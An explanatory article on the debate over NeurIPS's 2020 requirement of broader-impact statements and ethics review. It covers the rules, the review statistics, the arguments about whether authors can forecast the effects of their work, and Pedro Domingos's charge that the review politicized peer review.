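# The debate over the NeurIPS broader-impact requirement of 2020

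## What NeurIPS required in 2020

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest annual conferences on machine learning. In February 2020 its organizers announced two new rules for that year's papers. Every submission had to include a broader impact statement, a section discussing the possible positive and negative effects of the work on society. A paper that raised ethical concerns could also go to a separate group of reviewers with expertise in ethics, whose assessment could lead to rejection. Within days, researchers were arguing about the rules on Twitter. In 2021 the organizers replaced the separate statement with a checklist but kept the ethics review.

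Researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals, but computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. They submit full papers, other researchers review them anonymously, and the accepted papers are presented as talks or posters. NeurIPS accepted 1,898 of 9,467 submissions for 2020, or 20%, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2020). The China Computer Federation, a professional society, gives the conference its class A rating, according to the *Report of NeurIPS 2020* (2021). A paper there helps a doctoral student find a job and a junior professor win tenure, so few researchers could ignore a condition on submission. The condition also affected many researchers outside universities. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) found at least one industry affiliation on nearly two in five of the accepted papers, and a Google affiliation on 13%.

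### The 2018 proposal

In 2018, Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and eleven co-authors had suggested using peer review in this way on the website of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists. In *It's Time to Do Something*, a later reposting of the text, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computing researchers described the expected benefits of their work but almost never the harms. They compared this to doctors reporting what a treatment cures and leaving out the side effects.

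Hecht and colleagues proposed that reviewers require authors to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Most papers already advertised their benefits, so in practice the change would add a discussion of negative impacts. Authors should also support each claimed impact, good or bad, with citations to earlier research or reputable journalism. Hecht and colleagues suggested press coverage as a first test of what counted as "reasonable". If the media had reported widely on a harm relevant to the paper, the authors should address it. For example, someone who built a new platform for online piecework would have to discuss very low pay, and might add what change to minimum-wage law would fix it.

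Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to be very critical of a grant proposal if the research would do more harm than good even with such repairs, because taxpayers should not fund research that hurts them. They thought conferences should still publish such papers, but that employers should weigh a record of choosing antisocial projects in hiring and promotion, much as they weigh plagiarism. NeurIPS did not adopt this career penalty, but it went further than Hecht and colleagues on publication, because its ethics review could lead to a paper's rejection.

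Hecht and colleagues foresaw two of the main objections. The first was that nobody can predict all the uses of a technology. They replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits, and that many harms are easy to foresee, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on employment. Driverless vehicles are an application with an obvious use, so the example is less help to someone who has proved a theorem about optimization. The second objection was that authors would paste the same stock text into paper after paper. Hecht and colleagues discouraged this but thought it better than the usual silence.

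### The disputed papers of 2019

The proposal was not adopted until several controversies made the gap in peer review hard to ignore. In June 2019, researchers at a large computer-vision conference presented Speech2Face, an algorithm that generates a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. In December, a team that included Rita Singh of Carnegie Mellon University presented a similar system at NeurIPS, and it caused an uproar on Twitter. Alex Hanna, a sociologist then at Google, called the work transphobic. Hanna objected that the paper treated gender as a physical property of the body, that the system would probably fail more often on transgender people and so misrepresent them, and that police could use it for surveillance. Singh replied that thousands of papers in hundreds of fields divide their results by gender. In the same discussion, a commenter asked whether anyone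 had thought of ethics boards for conferences.

A month earlier, at a conference on language processing, two researchers from Microsoft and two from a Chinese state laboratory had presented software that writes reader comments on news articles. Critics pointed out that its most obvious uses were trolling and disinformation. After this public dispute, Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratories, helped add a passage to the paper's final version acknowledging that people could use the technique to fake public comment for political ends. The passage was in effect a broader impact statement, but it took the dispute to get it written.

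It is unclear how directly these episodes led to the 2020 rules. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, told VentureBeat (2020) that the requirement might be a response to ethically questionable papers from the previous year, and gave the comment generator as an example. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the research laboratory DeepMind who led the new ethics review, did not think any single paper had been decisive, and said that something equally troubling would very likely have come through in 2020 if the conference had had no process for it.

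Existing safeguards were poorly suited to judging the consequences of later uses of research. University institutional review boards approve research on human subjects, but they look at the people taking part in a study, and US rules tell them to leave aside the long-range effects of applying the results. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compared the NeurIPS requirement with these boards and with the practices of some ACM networking conferences and public funders. The conferences examine the ethics of studies that involve users or their data. Funders such as the US National Science Foundation ask about effects on society, but their wording mostly invites applicants to list benefits. NeurIPS asked about both the benefits and the harms of later uses, for nearly every kind of paper. By the same comparison, its weakness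 was that researchers wrote the statement after finishing the research, whereas a review board or a funder can step in before it starts.

### The rules, step by step

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) contained two new rules. In a list of changes to the reviewing process, the program chairs (the researchers who ran submission and review that year) told authors to add a statement about the wider effects their work might have, good and bad, including its "future societal consequences". Under the evaluation criteria, they reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality. As examples, they gave work that would produce or entrench unfair bias and work whose main purpose was to hurt people, whether through its methods, data or application. Ofer (2020) copied both passages to the forum LessWrong in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include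 a statement*, and pointed out that neither had been in the call in previous years.

The broader-impact statement did not count toward the paper's eight-page limit. Authors could put it on extra pages before the references.

NeurIPS (2020) explained how to comply in a list of frequently asked questions. Authors whose work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application, could write that a broader impact discussion was "not applicable". Everyone else got a rough template, which covered a potential benefit, a possible negative consequence, and what could happen if the system failed. For more guidance, the organizers pointed to the proposal by Hecht and colleagues and to a blog post from the Centre for Governance of AI, a research group. Authors probably worried most about being rejected over the broader impact section, but the organizers said the program chairs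 would not reject a paper solely because of it.

The two rules appeared as consecutive questions on the form for technical reviewers, the researchers who judge a submission's scientific quality. According to NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers judged the broader-impact statement in question 11, answering "yes", "no" or "only partially" to whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work. In question 12, they said whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns. The organizers told them to keep their overall score, from 1 to 10, independent of that answer, so they could flag a paper and still score it highly.

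A flag went first to the area chair, a senior researcher who oversaw about 20 submissions. If the area chair shared the concern, the paper could go on to ethics review, but only papers with strong technical reviews did, since the others would be rejected anyway. The program chairs recruited 22 ethics reviewers with backgrounds in AI policy, fairness and the ethics of machine learning. Partnership on AI's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* lists Gabriel as the conference's ethics advisor.

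### Where the official messages conflicted

NeurIPS announcements conflicted on when authors had to submit the statements and whether reviewers would consider them. In February Michael Littman, the communications chair, told VentureBeat that the statements would appear only in the camera-ready versions, the final texts that authors hand in after acceptance, to protect double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. He also said that reviewers and area chairs would assess technical contributions only. But in its answers to authors, NeurIPS told them to "include the section in the submission for review", and the review form had its own question about the section.

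The mix-up may come from another addition to the same call, a disclosure of funding and competing interests, which the chairs did reserve for the camera-ready version. A list of sponsors can reveal who wrote a paper, which a paragraph about the misuse of a method seldom does.

How much weight the ethics reviewers' opinion carried is also unclear. Littman said a flagged paper would need their positive assessment to be accepted, which is close to a veto. According to the program chairs' later account, the original technical reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and the program chairs all took part in any decision to reject a paper.

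A subtler problem was that the broader-impact statement could influence the ethics review. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who did not publish at NeurIPS, tried to piece the official messages together after the conference. *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (Hullman, 2020) concluded that the rules were consistent on paper: reviewers judged the statement by how well it disclosed impacts, and anyone who wanted to reject a paper on ethical grounds had to point to the work itself. But reviewers also read the statement. If a speech-recognition paper mentions that its method would make covert surveillance easier, a reviewer who had not thought of surveillance now has a reason to answer "yes" to question 12, and the ethics review that follows can end in rejection. The formal grounds for rejection would be the work, not the statement, but Hullman thought that an author who knew of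 a danger reviewers might miss was slightly safer not mentioning it.

The review statistics suggest that this risk was small in 2020, but authors writing their statements in June had no way to know that.

### What happened to the papers

The program chairs published their figures after the decisions, and Hullman quotes the relevant passages. About 9% of submissions had no broader impact section, and most of the rest had one of about 100 words. The chairs rejected no paper for leaving it out, but they required a statement in the camera-ready version, so they enforced the requirement only for accepted papers. On this point, Littman's description was close to what happened, regardless of what the instructions to authors said.

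The 9% are a different group from the authors who took the opt-out. Ashurst and colleagues read the final statements in all 1,898 accepted papers and found that 185, or 10%, in effect declined to discuss any impact, some by writing only "Not applicable". This was true of a quarter of theory papers but only 2% of applications papers. Three quarters of the theorists still wrote something, although the organizers had told them they need not. The median final statement had 138 words, somewhat more than was typical at submission. This does not show that authors expanded their statements, because the submission figure includes papers that were later rejected.

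Very few papers went through ethics review. Technical reviewers flagged a few dozen, and 13 of these had strong enough technical reviews to go forward. The program chairs rejected four of the 13 on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions. Some of the seven had to thoroughly revise the broader impact section to explain the risks and ways to reduce them more clearly, and others had to make changes such as removing a problematic dataset. The remaining two presumably passed without conditions. A poor statement could therefore delay a paper's acceptance, but only once ethics review had begun.

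The share of submissions that four papers represent depends on the stage at which submissions are counted. The official figure is 9,467. Yuan (2020), in *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List*, reported that authors registered 12,115 abstracts and submitted 9,467 full papers, of which 8,186 reached reviewers after withdrawals, formal violations and a first round of quick rejections.

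Ethics review led to the rejection of four of 9,467 submissions, or 0.04%. That figure slightly understates its effect, because most submissions failed on technical grounds before the question could arise. If all four papers would otherwise have been accepted, as their strong technical reviews suggest, ethics review removed four of 1,902 papers, or 0.2%. But of the 13 papers that reached the ethics reviewers, four were rejected and seven were accepted conditionally. It was hard for outsiders to tell why some were rejected and others conditionally accepted. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, described the criteria for the rejections as unclear and raised the concern that papers could fail because reviewers disliked their questions or results.

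## Could researchers forecast the effects of their work, and was it worth their time?

Only 13 papers reached the ethics reviewers, but everyone who submitted had to address the broader impact statement, even if only to write that it did not apply. Within about a day of the announcement, researchers were arguing over whether they were able to write one.

### The exchange on Twitter

Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student in machine learning at Cambridge, tweeted that the statements "might also help authors rethink/realise whether their work is worth submitting". Roger Grosse, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and a co-founder of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre, asked for an example of a paper that researchers should hold back for this reason.

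Joseph Redmon offered himself as an example. As a graduate student at the University of Washington, he had created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used program that recognizes objects in images fast enough to work on live video. In a tweet of February 20, reproduced in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*, he wrote that he had stopped doing computer vision research because "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore".

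Grosse was not persuaded, arguing that predicting how AI will affect society is hard and takes expertise, so professional researchers and organizations should do it instead of each paper's authors. Redmon replied that it was "a really bad argument" to say that researchers need not think about the effects of their work because it is hard and other people can do it for them, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*. This was a little unfair to Grosse, who worried that untrained people would do the job badly. Grosse told his followers that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues", and according to VentureBeat he suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors should have to publish statements about their own impact.

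Redmon's case does not quite answer Grosse's question, because he left over effects he had already seen. *Code No Evil*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that in a 2018 talk he described being "horrified" to learn that the US Army was using his algorithms to help battlefield drones track targets. The US Office of Naval Research had paid for part of the work, so he might have expected military interest. The same year, in his paper on the third version of YOLO, he joked bitterly about what Google, Facebook and the military would do with object detectors, and wrote that researchers had a duty to consider the harm their work might do. These remarks were close to a broader impact statement, two years before anyone required one, but he still released the paper and the software.

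Others objected to how Redmon had acted on his worries. Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, thought Redmon could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness, and some people suggested that he work only on something like medical imaging. The Batch also thought that opting out might achieve less than shaping the field from within. All of them assumed that Redmon had judged the dangers correctly, whereas Grosse doubted that authors could make such judgments. Redmon eventually returned to computer vision. He now works at the research institute Ai2 on models that analyze observations of the Earth for environmental and humanitarian groups, and in 2026 he again had a paper at a leading conference in the field.

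Brent Hecht, who had led the 2018 proposal, expected many researchers to quietly make a similar choice. He predicted that if authors had to be open about harms, some would pick another topic to avoid defending the work in front of an audience. He remembered a student whose poster left out the obvious negative effects of the research. When Hecht raised them, the student agreed and admitted to hoping that the research would fail. Hecht's prediction is hard to check because there is no record of the papers people decide not to write.

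This dispute mixes three claims. The first is that nobody can forecast the effects of a general method. The second is that specialists can, but authors cannot. The third is that asking authors to forecast effects does harm because it makes a hard task look easy.

### Can anyone forecast the effects of a general method?

Prunkl and colleagues were broadly sympathetic to the requirement but accepted much of the pessimistic case. A single machine-learning technique can have a wide range of applications, so it is hard to foresee which ones people will build. Predicting how those applications will affect society is harder still, even for the social scientists and ethicists who specialize in it. In a comment on Ofer's LessWrong post, David Kristoffersson wrote that machine-learning researchers would not by default have the training to analyze social consequences, and questioned whether anyone does.

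How convincing this is depends on what counts as a forecast. YOLO is a general method that can learn to detect cats or tanks. In April 2018 the newsletter Import AI (2018) pointed out that such systems are so broadly useful that bad actors will use them too. Nobody needed special training to see that, but it is a weak forecast. It doesn't specify who the bad actors are, how much damage they will do, or whether the benefits are larger, and a decision about whether to publish would depend on those things.

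The paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose text generator, was a more demanding case because its method was about as general as any at the 2020 conference. Its broader impact statement was the longest, at 4,337 words, and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Ashurst and colleagues note that this analysis was the main contribution of some of the paper's authors. So authors can say something substantial about a general method if they can assign people to the work, which few university groups can.

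Listing the "potential" impacts that NeurIPS asked for is much easier than predicting what will happen. I therefore think the claim that nobody can forecast the effects of research is right about how likely those effects are and what they add up to, but wrong about the kinds of use and misuse that a statement could reasonably list.

The objection is strongest for theoretical work. Someone who proves that an algorithm converges faster can say that this helps anyone who trains models, for good or ill, but the same sentence would fit hundreds of other papers.

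The opt-out for such authors removes much of the objection. But it also covered very general work with no foreseen application, and an author may foresee no application either because there is none or because they have not looked for one.

### Authors or specialists?

Grosse's point about expertise is stronger. Computer scientists usually have no training in anticipating social effects and do not know the literature. Prunkl and colleagues compare this with the reverse case, arguing that most people would find it inappropriate to ask ethicists to add a statement on which methods of implementing fairness are computationally feasible.

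Deborah Raji disagreed with leaving the job to people who study ethics or social impact, and called that attitude "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". She argued that industry is so involved in AI research that results reach the market very quickly, so authors should think about uses while they still can. But she also said that her own education had given her no real vocabulary for these questions, and that this was probably why people were "freaking out a little bit". Grosse had started from a premise close to this one and concluded that authors should hand the task over, while Raji thought they should learn to do it.

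Authors are better placed than outsiders to anticipate how their method will be used and where it will fail, because they know it well. They also know about it first, often years before a regulator hears of it. The developers of a face-matching system, for example, know which photographs they trained it on and for whom it makes more mistakes. But a sociologist knows more about what happens to someone the police arrest after a false match, so a good statement would need the knowledge of both.

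Some evidence on how researchers cope with such a task comes from a field far from machine learning. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a large British public funder, once asked applicants for grants in nanoscience for carbon capture to submit a "risk register". They had to list their project's possible effects on health, the environment and society, and estimate the level of risk and uncertainty for each. Peer reviewers read the registers, and the funding panel treated them as a secondary criterion, according to a workshop summary by EPSRC (2010).

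Owen and Goldberg reported in *Responsible Innovation* (2010) that most applicants mainly listed risks they could identify and manage with reasonable certainty, namely those to the health of their own laboratory staff from making and handling nanoparticles. They named few wider environmental effects and no future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said that they lacked guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth".

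Some applicants did much better. They had brought in investigators from outside engineering and nanoscience, and they planned to look for new effects as the project went on instead of trying to predict everything in advance. Some also planned to ask the public whether those effects were acceptable.

This supports Grosse's view that researchers on their own miss the larger effects. It gives less support to his remedy, because the good proposals came from researchers working with specialists, not from specialists working alone. The comparison has weaknesses. The teams that recruited social scientists probably already cared more about the issue, and all the teams were competing for money, which gave them a reason to mention only risks that sounded manageable. NeurIPS authors had a similar reason to be cautious, but they were writing late in a project, often close to a deadline, when it was harder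 to get help.

There would also be too few specialists to take on the whole task. NeurIPS had 22 ethics reviewers, or one for every 430 submissions. People at the EPSRC workshop suggested assessing impacts for a whole research programme instead of for each project. In machine learning, hundreds of papers might then refer to one careful study of face recognition. Jessica Hullman later proposed in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) that authors cite existing critical work, which would use specialists' time in a similar way.

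### Is a poor statement worse than none?

Prunkl and colleagues describe how the trivialization that Grosse feared could happen. Authors might think a short statement can fully anticipate the consequences of their research. Shallow assessments might become more common than careful study, and readers might feel safe because a statement failed to mention a risk. Adding the section at the end of a finished paper could also suggest that ethics is an afterthought. Similarly, the British funding body UK Research and Innovation dropped a separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

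Gordon Seidoh Worley, another commenter on LessWrong, expected plenty of poor statements but thought the worst outcome was some extra "fluff" from authors who would otherwise have ignored safety completely. He hoped the habit of writing them would eventually make safety research more acceptable in the field.

To find out whether the rule made researchers take these questions less seriously, someone would have to compare their attitudes before and after it, and nobody seems to have done so for 2020. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that the many very short statements could be read as a sign of trivialization. Grosse was probably right that many authors would treat the task lightly, but an author who wrote 30 careless words may have cared just as little the year before, when there was no section to fill in.

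His alternative, statements from corporate sponsors, has some merit because companies that sell AI products know more about their use than the author of a paper does. But it would miss cases like YOLO, because Redmon published his code openly and the army could use it without sponsoring the research.

### How long it took

Many researchers simply complained that they were already busy and the statement was extra work. Synced (2020) reported that submissions had risen by 38% that year and that NeurIPS, for the first time, required all authors to agree to review other papers if asked.

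The best figures on how long the statements took to write come from a small survey reported in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020). Abuhamad and Rheault, who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, asked researchers how they had written their statements and what they thought of the requirement. They distributed an anonymous online form through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media, and got 50 responses. About 72% of respondents were academics, and a third were graduate students.

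Only 37 of the 50 respondents (74%) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS, or one for every 256 submissions. Respondents volunteered, so people with strong feelings about the rule were probably more likely to answer. Abuhamad and Rheault collected no demographic information and did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors overall, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

A large majority of submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Thirty-one of the 37 submitters (83.8%) wrote it with their co-authors, without outside help. Almost half said it was not challenging. Sixteen were confident or very confident that they had met the requirement, although around 33 found it unclear how reviewers would judge this. More than three quarters believed the statements played no part in the decision on their paper.

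These answers fit Grosse's fear fairly well, since people who had never done this before found it easy and did it quickly. The answers would also make sense if authors thought nobody would take the section into account and so saw no reason to spend long on it. Most of those who spent less than an hour got their papers accepted. Authors who sought help seemed to do a little better, but there were at most six of them.

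The written comments ranged from contempt to approval. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one person wrote. Another called the statement "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers". Some theorists found the exercise speculative because their work was far from any application, and other respondents said they did not feel qualified. Supporters valued thinking about impact more than the statement itself, and one wrote that the rule "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

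Respondents also split over whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, with 28 (56%) saying no and 22 (44%) saying yes. Those who said no did not necessarily oppose the rule. Some may have wanted a narrower question, and Abuhamad and Rheault had the impression that most respondents thought assessing impact was important but were unsure who should do it and how. Early- and mid-career researchers liked the framing better than students and senior researchers did.

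Respondents agreed much more on what would have helped. Examples of good statements came first, wanted by 92% (46 people if everyone answered the question, 34 if only submitters did), and guidelines came second. NeurIPS heard something similar in its own survey of authors. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the next year's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility, and promised to place "minimal burden" on them.

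If writing a statement took one to two hours for each of the roughly 8,600 submissions that had one, the total was 8,600 to 17,200 hours, or five to ten people working full time for a year. The true figure could be well outside this range, because the estimate rests on 37 people's memories and several co-authors may have spent time on the same statement. Still, two hours is less than half a percent of the work on a paper that took one person three months. Reviewing one other paper, which authors also had to agree to do, probably took longer.

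The burden objection is weak as a complaint about what authors did in 2020, but it becomes serious if the statements are supposed to be good. Suppose every statement took a day of an author's time and a day of a social scientist's. That is much less than the better nanoscience teams planned, yet the total would be about 17,000 working days, or more than 75 years of full-time work. Four fifths of that time would go into papers that NeurIPS then rejected, unless the conference asked for the careful version only after acceptance.

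## Did the requirement politicize peer review?

In February, most of the complaints were about the broader impact statement. In early December, Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, started an argument on Twitter about the ethics review. He called it "alarming" that NeurIPS was rejecting papers on ethical grounds and asked, "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?" According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, he also asked since when scientific conferences had been "in the business of policing the perceived ethics of technical papers".

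### Domingos's case

Domingos explained his position at more length in The Spectator Australia, in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), and in Quillette, in *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021). Both are polemics, but they contain a serious argument. NeurIPS had reserved the right to reject work that would "create or reinforce unfair bias", and even people who oppose unfair bias, as nearly everyone does, disagree about what it is. Domingos's example was a credit-scoring program that researchers adjust until it accepts as many women as men. He thought this could make the program reject better-qualified applicants, and that such "debiasing" adds a bias. Many fairness researchers would say that the bias was there before the adjustment. A reviewer who rules on such a paper is taking a side in a political dispute, and if most reviewers are on the same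 side, they could keep the other side's work out of the field's main conference.

In Quillette, Domingos described the rule's other ground for rejection, that a paper's main purpose is harm or injury, as less controversial.

His argument is stronger than he made it, because two common definitions of fairness usually cannot both hold. A commenter pointed this out on the blog of Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, under a post about the Spectator article titled *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*. Suppose a program labels prisoners as high-risk or low-risk before a parole hearing. In each of two groups, 80% of the people it labels high-risk would commit another crime, and so would 20% of those it labels low-risk, so each label indicates the same risk in both groups.

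But suppose the program labels 50 of 100 people high-risk in the first group and only 20 of 100 in the second. Of the 50 people in the first group who would stay out of trouble, it labels 10 high-risk, or 20%. In the second group, it labels 4 of 68 such people high-risk, or 6%. One researcher can call the program fair because its labels are correct 80% of the time in both groups, while another can call it unfair because a harmless person in the first group is more than three times as likely to be labeled high-risk. Both have the arithmetic right, so a reviewer cannot settle the disagreement by checking the paper more carefully.

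Domingos also argued that researchers were afraid to object. He wrote in The Spectator Australia that attacks on prominent people sent a chilling message to everyone else, especially junior researchers. He named the heads of AI at Google and Facebook as earlier targets. If he was right, the organizers could not take silence as agreement and might never hear objections to their bad decisions.

### The replies

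Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that people like Domingos lacked the humility to admit they had no skills in qualitative work. "Qualitative methods have rigor," she wrote, and she added that ethical assessments can generalize. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ethics reviewers just report their feelings, since a trained reviewer can check whether people consented to the use of their photographs, or whether there is any evidence for a predicted harm. It works less well for the parole example, where two rigorous reviewers could still disagree because they care about different errors.

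In a long statement on Twitter, the leaders of the University of Washington's computer science school accused Domingos of belittling people and playing down valid concerns. They wrote that potential for harm does not necessarily cancel the value of research, but that "none of us should be absolved from considering that impact". They also thought colleagues who disagreed about the approach should support trying different ones.

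This is a better argument for the broader impact statement than for the power to reject papers. Someone can believe that authors should think about harm and still not want reviewers to decide which harms are disqualifying. Domingos complained that his critics had taken his argument against politicization as a denial that any ethical considerations were valid. But he invited that reading by attacking the statements, the ethics review and fairness research together in his articles.

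Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, agreed with part of each side. He told GeekWire that considering the ethical impact of AI research was "absolutely essential", but he also found it hard to argue with Domingos's comments about online attacks and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas.

By then much of the argument had moved away from peer review. Domingos had got into a long Twitter quarrel with Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and research director at Nvidia, over an earlier change to the conference's name. Leaders at his university criticized him for using the word "deranged". Domingos complained that a Caltech professor had published a list of people who had merely followed him or liked one of his tweets. Anandkumar later apologized publicly and closed her account, which she said was partly for her own safety.

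The list made Domingos's point about fear more believable, since a doctoral student could now see a downside to liking a tweet. NeurIPS may have added to the worry by announcing on its homepage that it would not tolerate statements contrary to its mission and code of conduct. Domingos reported no formal professional consequences, but he was already retired.

Some senior researchers shared the worry about attacks. In *An Open Letter to the Communications of the ACM* (2020), signers including Judea Pearl and Scott Aaronson condemned academic boycotts, attempts to get people fired and public shaming. Fifty academics had signed when the organizers sent the letter on January 8, according to the later petition *Reaffirm core principles of scientific inquiry*. Domingos signed too, and in Quillette he cited the letter as a sign that moderates were speaking up. But the letter does not mention NeurIPS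 or ethics review, so it is poor evidence of opposition to either. The most relevant passage is a demand that scientific debate be free of "prior restraint as to topic or viewpoint", which would rule out rejecting a paper for asking an unwelcome question.

### How unusual was the ethics review?

Domingos was right that NeurIPS had rejected papers on ethical grounds, but it rejected only four of 9,467 submissions for that reason. He also made the rules sound more intrusive than they were. He wrote that most papers were "subject to review by an ethics board", but only 13 went through such a review. He complained that a paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on its social goods and evils, although "not applicable" would have been enough for many such papers.

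The number of rejections did not grow afterwards either. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reported one rejection on ethical grounds among 9,122 submissions to the main track. The following year, the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four papers (NeurIPS, 2022). These figures make it hard to argue that ethics reviewers were keeping large numbers of papers out of the conference, but they don't measure how many authors dropped a topic or softened a claim before submitting.

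Domingos wrote in the Spectator that NeurIPS was an outlier in requiring broader impact statements, which was basically true of conferences. His tweet suggested more broadly that conferences had no business judging ethics at all, but by 2020 several computing conferences had been doing so for years. Prunkl and colleagues list four on networking and performance measurement (HotNets, SIGCOMM, IMC and SIGMETRICS) that required institutional review board approval for research on users or their data and also reserved the right to make their own ethical assessment. Two leading security conferences told authors to explain how they would deal with any vulnerabilities they had exposed.

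The best-known case came up at SIGCOMM in 2015. Burnett and Feamster's *Encore* (2014) described a way to measure internet censorship using other people's browsers. When someone visited a participating website, code made their browser try to load material from another site their government might be blocking, then reported whether it had worked. The visitors did not know about this and had not agreed to it. Some were in countries such as China and Iran, where requesting a banned page might conceivably get someone into trouble. After discussions about this risk, the researchers limited the tests to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, because ordinary web pages trigger requests to those sites all the time.

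The program committee liked the technical work but did not want to endorse the experiments. It published the paper with a signing statement at the top, which was unprecedented, according to *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research. The committee explained that it would have rejected the paper without review if the authors had not consulted their institutional review boards, or if the boards had found the research unethical. The boards had not flagged it, partly because they look for human subjects, and Narayanan and Zevenbergen concluded in *No Encore for Encore?* that the project did not yet meet the standard definition of human-subjects research. The Oxford Internet Institute reported that SIGCOMM's organizers regularly received other submissions that seemed ethically dubious.

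Conferences already considered the ethics of how a study was conducted, but NeurIPS extended this to later uses of the results. This leaves much more room for political disagreement, because a reviewer has to decide which future uses are likely and which of them are bad. The Association for Computational Linguistics also asked its reviewers to consider ethical impact in 2020, and the main American AI society decided to follow.

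### Can an algorithm be biased?

Domingos described algorithms as "mathematically incapable of bias" and wrote that they can no more be racist or sexist than the formula *y* = *ax* + *b*. If algorithms could not be biased, an ethics reviewer would have little to look for in many of these papers.

Gelman replied that the problem is usually in *x*. If *x* is biased, then *ax* + *b* will be biased too. Suppose a court scores people by their number of past arrests, with the formula *y* = 10*x* + 5. Two people have committed the same offences, but the police patrol one person's neighborhood more heavily and have arrested that person twice and the other once. Their scores are 25 and 15. The formula treats both numbers the same way, so a difference in policing becomes a difference in apparent danger. In general, if *x* is too high by *d*, the score is too high by *ad*. Someone who knew *d* could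 subtract it first, which would remove a bias rather than add one.

In practice people rarely know *d*, and Gelman thought Domingos was partly right about that case. The same score can favor a group in one setting and hurt it in another, and a clumsy correction can make things worse. But Gelman thought Domingos was far too confident that existing credit or parole systems were free of bias, since people had built them and chosen their inputs.

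Some commenters defended Domingos by saying he meant only the instructions, not the data. He did concede in the article that "data can have biases, of course". But the NeurIPS rule covered "methods, applications, or data", so this defense doesn't address most of what the rule covered. Gelman's reply shows that there was something real to review, but not that reviewers would agree on what to do about it. Gelman deliberately didn't discuss the politics.

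### The unpublished criteria

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow made a narrower complaint on Computational Complexity, that unclear criteria might hide dislike of a paper's question or results. He had himself proposed an ethics board for theoretical computer science in 2014, mainly to handle plagiarism and disputes over credit. He accepted that NeurIPS might have had legitimate reasons for the four rejections, such as a breach of professional ethics or results based on a biased dataset, but he had not seen the process and could not tell. A reader asked whether the criteria were transparent and said it would be ironic if they were not.

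This concern does not depend on how many papers were rejected. SIGCOMM's committee publicly admitted that its field had no accepted guidelines for such experiments, and it published its reasons alongside the paper, so anyone could dispute them. NeurIPS could not easily do the same for papers it had rejected, because conferences normally keep those submissions confidential, but it could have published a short anonymous description of each problem. Without these descriptions, researchers working on sensitive topics had to guess what was acceptable, and cautious ones would probably have avoided borderline work.

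In 2020, NeurIPS reserved the right to reject papers solely on ethical grounds and used it, but even specialists could get this rule wrong. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) says that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on those grounds that year.

Prunkl and colleagues warned that the requirement could polarize researchers along political or institutional lines and make scientific articles more political. They thought resistance would grow if people attributed decisions to bias or political opinion, and recommended that conferences publish their procedures and benchmarks. They also cited research showing that institutional review boards often reach different verdicts, even though their task is much better defined.

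Figures from 2021 suggest that ethics reviewers had the same difficulty. Percentages from Bengio and colleagues imply that the two ethics reviewers disagreed on whether there was an ethical issue in about a quarter of the papers they both read, compared with half if they had tossed coins. The technical reviewers who decided which papers to flag were less consistent. In an experiment, two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Some reviewers had flagged papers because the results were badly presented, which is close to what Fortnow feared, although their objection was not political.

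Reviews can be inconsistent without being ideologically biased, and those that became public in 2021 look fairly mild. Liu and colleagues read 96 of them and found that reviewers asked authors to add something in 64, usually more discussion or documentation, and to remove something in six. In one of those six, the reviewer told authors to drop experiments that predicted whether people were attractive, on the grounds that attractiveness was "not a question devoid of politics". Domingos could fairly have cited that review as evidence. The sample also leaves out the reviews of 215 rejected papers, where any serious abuse would be most likely to appear.

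NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* narrowed the ethical grounds for rejection to rare cases of gross violation. Area chairs made the decision, and ethics reviewers only made recommendations. The guidelines came too late to help anyone judge the four decisions of 2020.

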